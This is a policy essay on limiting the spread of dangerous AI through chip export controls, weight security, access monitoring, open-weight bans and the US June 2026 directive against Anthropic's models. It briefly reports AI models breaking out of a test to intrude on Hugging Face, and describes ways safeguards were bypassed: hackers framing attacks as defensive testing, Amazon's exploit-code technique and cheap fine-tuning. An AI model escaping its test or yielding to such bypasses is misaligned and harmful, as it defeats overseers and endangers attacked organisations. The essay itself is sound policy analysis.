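The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that these chips have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must show, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The department can choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

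Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide a violation, which is why nuclear inspectors value short-notice visits. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the sampling calculation, which assumes nobody has rearranged the chips for the visit. The Commerce Department could respond by ordering surprise audits, but those are more intrusive for the buyer and need firmer consent from the host government.

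By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century. The text published on 8 December includes chip tracking, greater congressional power over chip exports and an 18-month ban on selling Blackwell chips to China. The House had not yet voted on it.

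### Locating a chip by signal delay

A computer can also check a chip's location without anyone visiting. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip digitally signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that another machine cannot easily answer in its place.

No signal travels faster than light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so

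greatest possible distance = 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to a data centre near Singapore and keeps a server in the city. If a chip replies to the server after 1 millisecond, it is within about 100 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because a reply from there would travel about 2,600 km and take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network or an indirect cable adds delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to answer could be nearby or 3,000 km away. Officials would have to treat a slow reply, or no reply, as a reason to investigate. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location. The estimate also needs a margin for error, because a radio signal travels through the air at about 300 km per millisecond, which widens the 100 km circle to 150 km. The extra 50 km hardly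 matters when distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen but could matter near a border.

For the buyer, this is far less invasive than a visit. The check reveals which chip responded and roughly where it is, but nothing about the programs or data on it. The buyer must still let its machines respond to a foreign server, and needs some assurance that the software does nothing else. The method also cannot detect rental, because a chip in Singapore stays there even when someone in another country is using it.

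Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chip tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Congressman Bill Foster in private that they could do it. Foster sponsors the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing, so his account is not conclusive. The physics is simple, and most of the doubt is about how to protect the keys and run the system across very large numbers of chips. The act would also let the department accept site inspections or companies' own declarations instead of tracking.

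### How many chips get through

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz estimates chip smuggling by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 90,000 chips, assuming each costs $35,000 including its share of the server. Trade records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and this comparison covers only one route.

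*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips for all routes together over the same two years. That is as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) measures the flow by power draw and finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

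The two larger estimates differ by roughly a factor of two, although part of the difference may come from the periods they cover. Both are minimum figures. The gap between them shows how quickly analysts lose track of chips after a sale. They can estimate the world's total production fairly well, but not how many hundreds of thousands of those chips are in China.

How much gaps in chip controls matter depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. Against China, incomplete controls still have some effect. Suppose Grunewald is right that smuggled and rented chips supply almost half of China's AI computing power, and that China's total grows as fast as the world's. Cutting off all those chips would then set China back by about seven months, because global capacity doubles in that time.

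A small group needs far fewer chips, since eight are enough to run a copy of Beam at full precision. If one in every 10,000 of the 450,000 smuggled chips reached terrorists, they would have 45, enough for five copies. No system of licences and audits is likely to stop so small a leak, and the group could also rent chips or buy them legally through a front company. Chip controls can keep small groups from training a frontier model or running thousands of copies of one, but cannot reliably keep those groups from running a few copies of a model they already have.

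### Who gets inspected instead

Denying chips spares the leading states the inspections they fear most, because American officials can deny chips to a Chinese laboratory without entering it or reading its code. Most of the checks are instead on buyers, resellers and cloud companies, many of them in third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, though some take place in China when Washington licenses a sale there.

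Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests why inspecting chip buyers is easier than inspecting rivals. The operator of a Malaysian data centre has much less to fear from what American inspectors might learn than the operator of a Chinese military one, and the inspectors want only a narrow set of facts. The United States can also withhold chips that the Malaysian operator wants, but it lacks that leverage over a rival's laboratory that already has its chips.

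Third countries may still object. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into tiers. It gave close allies easy access to chips, refused adversaries and set quotas for many of the countries in between. Within four months the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. Shifting inspection to friendly countries therefore has drawbacks too, some of which fall on the exporter.

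The checks also have to last as long as the policy does, and American policy has changed direction several times since 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between trading chip access for concessions from Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly, and predicts a policy in between. A third country may see little reason to spend money and goodwill policing chips for Washington if Washington is selling similar chips to China.

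Even if chip controls were perfectly enforced, neither superpower would learn from them what the other was doing with the chips it already had. The controls can work without that knowledge because they are meant only to limit the number of chips, but an agreement to stop dangerous training would need it.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, reject the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power that went into it. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses small models with millions of weights, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Chinese researchers have assembled an image dataset to train a model to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of system needs a frontier data centre. Chinese companies have also built strong general models,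 including DeepSeek's R1, on chips that complied with the export rules of the time.

A limit on compute therefore misses some dangerous systems and catches some harmless ones. Gupta and Reddie also think such a limit invites political bargaining. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations because of fears about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but no one had defined which abilities would count as a weapon. They argue that without such a definition, the government needed no evidence about danger to reverse its policy on the H200, and the debate shifted to industry and competitiveness. They propose defining weaponisation by its effects and regularly testing what AI systems can do.

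Gupta and Reddie themselves explain the case for counting chips, which is that an agency can write a limit on a chip's performance into a rule, check it when the chip ships and audit the data centre afterwards. Officials cannot track data and algorithms in the same way. Gupta and Reddie's tests of a model's abilities would measure danger more directly, but the tester needs access to the system, which a rival government is unlikely to give. Tests also come after training, when a dangerous model already exists. And a government determined to sell could renegotiate a limit on abilities as easily as one on chips.

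Compute is a reasonable proxy for danger when the danger comes from scale, as with training the largest general-purpose models or running thousands of automated researchers. It is a poor proxy for the danger of a drone that recognises targets, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

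## Keeping models from spreading

Chip controls cannot reliably stop a small group from running a model it already has, so governments that want to keep a dangerous ability from such groups have to keep the model from them. This requires separate defences against thieves copying the weights, competitors training imitations on the model's answers, customers misusing the model over the internet, and the developer publishing the weights for anyone to download.

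| Route | Countermeasure | Main cost | Whom to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Computer security and staff vetting | Slower work and fewer foreign researchers | Employees and hackers |
| Imitation from outputs | Identity checks and limits on heavy use | Lost sales and less privacy | Customers who collect answers in bulk |
| Paid access | Filters, monitoring and identity checks | Refusals of harmless requests | All customers |
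| Open release | A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models | Fewer models that users can run privately | Developers in every country |

A state can apply the first three defences to its own companies without inspecting a rival's laboratory. A ban on open releases also requires no such inspection, but it works only if developers in every leading state refrain from releasing models openly.

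### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want laboratories to be secure against well-funded terrorist groups and employees who might leak a model out of conviction. Some people in the field believe everyone should have the technology, and a few believe AI systems themselves should be free. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said "succession to AI is inevitable".

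Much of the proposed defence is ordinary office security, such as two-step logins, automatic screen locks and closed blinds during internal presentations. Only employees who need the weights would have access to them. A company could also claim, truthfully or not, that its models contain hidden backdoors, so that a thief would hesitate to rely on a stolen copy. Governments could loosen the laws that limit background checks on job applicants and tell companies more about how foreign hackers operate.

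The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Beam's take up about a terabyte. If the computers that store them could send out only 10 megabits a second, copying the weights would take about nine days, or three if the thief compressed them first, and someone might notice in that time. The limit would not stop an employee with a portable drive, so vetting staff matters as much as the software.

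Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect laboratories to keep out a superpower. Blocking every route for espionage could take years of extreme effort. Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues might not pass the vetting for secret work. Dismissing all these people would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher also doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

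Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this weakness because they worry more about terrorists than about the Chinese government. A government that steals a model has reasons to guard its copy and is much less likely than a terrorist group to make a bioweapon. This argument is reasonable for terrorism, provided the thief's security is no worse than the victim's. But it does not help a state that wants to stay ahead of its rival. With stolen weights, China could skip the most expensive part of building a frontier model and use its chips to run it.

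Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. Scher points out that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge that an employee can remember and take to the next job. He cites American nuclear weapons law, which classifies design information by default, as a precedent. A similar rule for AI could cover university researchers who have never worked for the government.

Developers have not yet agreed on how much security is enough. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

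### Imitating a model from its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, lists possible countermeasures, including hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs, watermarks in the model's text, registries of where models came from, and intellectual property claims. Encryption protects the weights, but a competitor can distil a model using only the answers that any customer receives. Watermarks and registries might help to prove the copying afterwards, but by then the imitation exists, and a court in the original developer's country may have no power over the company that made it.

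That leaves the seller to look for suspicious customers. Suppose a competitor wants a million answers and spreads its questions over 2,000 accounts and 50 days. Each account asks only ten questions a day, like any other user. The seller would have to link the accounts through their payment details or the similarity of their questions. Stricter identity checks would make this easier, but they would reduce some customers' privacy and lose the seller some sales.

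A model trained to imitate another may also lack abilities that the original refuses to use. The technology site The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in tests of hacking ability. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because a model that refuses to write attack code gives its imitators few examples to learn from. If the guess is right, safeguards against misuse might also slow imitation.

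### Selling access

A developer that sells access to its model can monitor it for abuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the hackers had convinced the model it was doing defensive testing. The model carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The safeguards had failed, but the company could still find the campaign and stop it. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring how they used it.

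Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who finds a small gap in them usually gets only a harmless answer. Widening this safety margin blocks more programmers doing ordinary work. Anthropic also keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate abuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this policy has "real costs for us with customers".

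Hendrycks and colleagues would relax the filters for people with a good reason. A virologist who showed who she is and what she works on could ask about dangerous pathogens, while new anonymous accounts would remain fully restricted. They also want governments to test safeguards, because much of what is known about weapons of mass destruction is classified. They prefer legal liability to licensing, since good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

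Some developers also let customers train a model further on their own examples, which can undo its safety training. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. A company that offers this service has to check the training examples as well as the conversations.

### The June 2026 directive

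In June 2026 the US government used export controls to withhold a model that customers were already using. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending software. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

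On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. In his letter, quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick gave the reason that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

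Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick based the order on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada,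 sued to overturn the order.

Outsiders had trouble judging the order because the government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes private letters of this kind as a fairly regular tool for blocking chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick loosened the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reproduces the exemption, which covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, so for a few days selected users could work with the less guarded version while the public could not use the more guarded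 one.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine programming more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about ways around their safeguards, and computing power for tests.

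### What the directive achieved

For 18 days the United States denied Fable 5 to Chinese and Russian intelligence using only its authority over one American company, without sending an inspector to either country.

The directive also denied the model to many people who posed no threat. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts, which gave their governments a reason to want AI of their own. Some of those users would have been defending computer networks. A narrower order might have spared them. It would not have required inspections of rival laboratories, but Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of Fable's users, who it says numbered in the hundreds of millions.

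The benefit was probably small. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's exercise, every model it tested, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere anything they lost in June.

Lutnick may have feared that a better technique than Amazon's would unlock abilities that only Mythos had. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave some basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But Amazon's technique did not unlock Mythos's unique abilities, and Anthropic knew of no method that unlocked the model's hacking skills in general.

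Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a bypass had to be before the government should step in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. With a scale like this, Lutnick could have weighed the technique's score against the disruption, although a company should not be the only one to decide its own score.

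### Kimi K3

An order to an American company has no effect on a Chinese one. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable returned, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

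The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated as probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any of the flaws, while the best closed models did on about 20.

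The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. The 10% figure is a rough estimate based on a single success, and it applies only to a badly defended target. The simulated network had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real security team might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out.

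A criminal would also find the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models smaller than the scores suggest. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks despite its own safeguards.

The two institutes' method is also relevant to the debate on verification, because they measured the abilities of a rival's model by using it, without entering Moonshot's offices or examining its chips. A test like this can show what a released model does, but not what the company is training next. It also gave the institutes no power over the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights. The company could have done so even if the results had been alarming.

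### How far behind open models are

Developers released more capable open-weight models in the autumn. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo's on 1 December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag behind closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability.

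Epoch AI instead compares open and closed models on its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares them by the length of the tasks they can complete. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, and Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap in hacking ability.

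| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release | Raschka |
| General | Best open models, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | Best open models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

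The lag grows until the next open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The lag at release has not fallen steadily either. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3. These figures all compare publicly available models. Laboratories may have had equally good models earlier and kept them private, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

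UK AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed from the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's later figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's newer range, but the two used different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened again. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

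If open models continue to trail closed ones by a few months, the United States can keep a closed model's abilities from outsiders for only that long, unless it can also prevent open releases.

### Would a ban drive users out of sight?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Developers could still freely publish the weights of weaker models.

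Such a ban would deprive legitimate users of models that they can run on their own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt to their needs, and count on not to change or disappear. Open models are also often cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, against $85 with the closed models that perform similarly. Open models matter most in countries with few AI chips. Gomes cites research which found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, 30 of them with GPUs. Elsewhere, users usually have to choose between a small model on local servers and a foreign company's service.

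Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved software and suppliers abroad, and regulators will see less of what they do. He points to a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden public AI tools.

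This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions make the world less safe. A bioweapons rule is not aimed at office workers who use a banned chatbot. Regulators already cannot see people who run open models at home, so a ban would hide little that they can see today. Gomes's argument about countries is stronger. If American developers stopped publishing weights, foreign governments and companies might switch to Chinese models, over which the US government has no influence.

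He proposes letting models circulate and controlling the chips that run them instead. New chips would record their activity and limit unapproved work, under an international body somewhat like the IAEA. Regulators could then tolerate open weights, but only if they put a monitor in every important data centre, including those of rival states. That is close to the invasive verification that non-proliferation is supposed to avoid, and it would take years to work because today's chips lack the necessary features.

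The main reply to Gomes is that nobody can undo an open release. UK AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies, and Gomes himself reports that removing the safeguards takes minutes and a few dozen training examples. A developer who holds a model back for six months, by contrast, can still publish it if it proves harmless.

So there is a good case for waiting when a model might help someone make a pathogen, but the case is weaker for hacking, where defenders can use the same model. In July, several OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of another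 expert, Papadatos, that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

Waiting also achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. The US government does not yet try to prevent this. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly exclude open ones.

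## How long denial lasts as AI gets cheaper

Even a complete ban on open releases of dangerous models would only delay their spread, because training a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year. Groups that cannot afford it today will be able to later.

### A dearer frontier and cheaper copies

The best models need more compute each year. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if the recent trend lasts until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as in early 2026. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match a given older model keeps falling.

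*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The best model near the end of that period took almost 5,000 times as much compute to train as the best one near the beginning, and scale accounted for 80–90% of the performance of such models. But the compute needed to reach a modest score on a general test, first achieved in January 2023, fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

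Some of the savings come from better designs, such as the transformer, the neural network behind most current language models. Others come from filtering training data more carefully and writing artificial examples of the skills developers want. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that better data may explain much of the improvement. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can save even more. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took about 3% of the compute to train.

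Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, explains why the two trends call for different policies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies with a frontier target, which concern the best models of the day, whatever they can do, from policies with a fixed-capability target, which concern a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage.

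Keeping AI from terrorists means denying them a fixed level of capability, since an attacker needs only a model good enough for the attack. Toner compares the problem to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

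### Counting the years

If the compute needed for an ability falls by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches some smaller amount is

years = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start and C₁ is the smaller amount. Suppose that the first model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The table shows how long it would take for smaller training runs to produce the same ability, at three different rates of progress. The number of GPUs assumes that each one works as fast as those that trained Beam.

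| Compute needed (FLOP) | GPUs for a one-month run | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× a year | Years at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 140,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 14,000 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,400 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 10²³ | 140 | 6.3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 10²² | 14 | 8.4 | 4 | 2.2 |

Once the ability takes only 10²³ FLOP to train, a group with eight GPUs could train the model in about 17 months. Cheaper chips let anyone on a fixed budget afford the training sooner. If computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year and training efficiency grows threefold, the cost of training falls by a factor of 3.9 each year. A thousandfold fall then takes 5.1 years, compared with 6.3 years from efficiency gains alone.

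All these figures assume that each group has to train its own model. Outsiders are likely to get the ability much sooner from a company that publishes its model. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and even if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, it falls only two- to fourfold in that time. The company would still need tens of thousands of GPUs to train the model, but everyone else would need only enough to run it. Chip controls can therefore delay outsiders for years only if governments also prevent open releases of the dangerous models.

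### Three times a year or sixty?

Barnett reports published estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The low estimate is from Ho et al. (2024), who used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training. The high one is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the effects of post-training. For each level on an index of general ability, Scher identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them to estimate how fast the requirement was falling.

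The rates varied by level. Scher's figure of 60 is an average weighted toward the levels he trusted most, while the median is 16. He forecast a rate of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

Ho's best guess in 2026 was that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Across that range, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP would take anywhere from ten years to less than two. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers may have only a handful of models to estimate a trend from. One such trend implied that efficiency was improving 30,000-fold a year. Developers can also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use, which makes progress look faster than it is.

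The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower but measures something slightly different. It combines four earlier figures into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, because he wants to know how many automated researchers a given stock of chips could support. If the compute needed for training fell at the same rate, the drop to 10²³ FLOP would take about seven and a half years. The price of using AI has fallen faster, by a factor of 13 in a year according to a September 2026 article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye for Epoch AI, but prices also depend on chips and competition.

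Assuming a constant yearly rate may also exaggerate how quickly small groups catch up. Ho describes experiments in which replacing an older type of network with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a tiny training run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also concludes that past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. A group with 140 GPUs may therefore gain less from new methods than a laboratory with 140,000. If researchers had only small clusters, however, they might put more effort into methods that suit that scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

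Three years is a reasonable central estimate for the fall to 10²³ FLOP, but the rate is too uncertain to base a policy on. A government that plans for six years of safety could get less than two.

### Better methods need few chips

Slowing the efficiency gains would make denial last longer. If the yearly gain dropped from 10x to 3x, denial would last more than six years instead of the three in the table. Chip controls are unlikely to slow these gains, because many of the ideas that make training more efficient came from small experiments.

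*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 improvements to pre-training used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and estimates how much computation the original experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the improvements needed fewer than eight H100 chips. The researchers who invented the transformer trained their models on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the power of one H100. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though some of these needed many chips for a brief test.

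Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that an idea works in large models. The experiments are also getting larger. If the trend continues, those behind a typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a strict limit on chips might then slow progress. He thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states for now. They can limit how large a model China trains, but Chinese researchers have enough chips to keep finding ways to train models with less compute.

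Using more compute to run a model can also improve its abilities. Today's reasoning models often do better when they run for longer, so a model trained below a legal threshold might match, on some tasks, one trained above it. Suppose longer running makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. Outsiders would then reach the same ability 2.1 years earlier if efficiency triples each year, or one year earlier if it rises tenfold each year. To cover that ability, the training threshold would have to be ten times lower.

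Barnett notes that if running a model for longer takes a great deal of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. That would help more against thousands of automated hackers working at once than against a group that needs one good pathogen design and can leave a few chips running for weeks.

### Inspection moves home

A government that wants to keep a fixed AI capability from spreading has to extend its controls as the compute needed to develop that capability falls. When training takes 140,000 GPUs, officials only have to watch a few companies. When it takes 1,400, they also have to watch smaller cloud providers and some research centres, and at 14, ordinary businesses and university departments too.

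Splitting a training run between several places makes denial harder. Barnett worries that developers may learn to train a dangerous model across internet-linked clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for traffic patterns that suggest a shared training run. They could also restrict sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres, which are easier to monitor. He thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

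Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run open-weight models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier on several tests. The real gap may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. But once a dangerous model is available to download and small enough to run on such a machine, a government would also need to watch anyone with a good gaming computer.

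In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect that controls on a fixed level of AI ability will extend to ever smaller organisations and perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise warn in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that lasting restrictions would require "increasingly draconian measures".

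This weakens the case for non-proliferation as a way to avoid invasive verification. The United States and China could still deny an ability to terrorists without inspecting each other's laboratories. But each government would need to know more and more about what its own companies, universities and citizens do with their computers, which would require more domestic inspectors.

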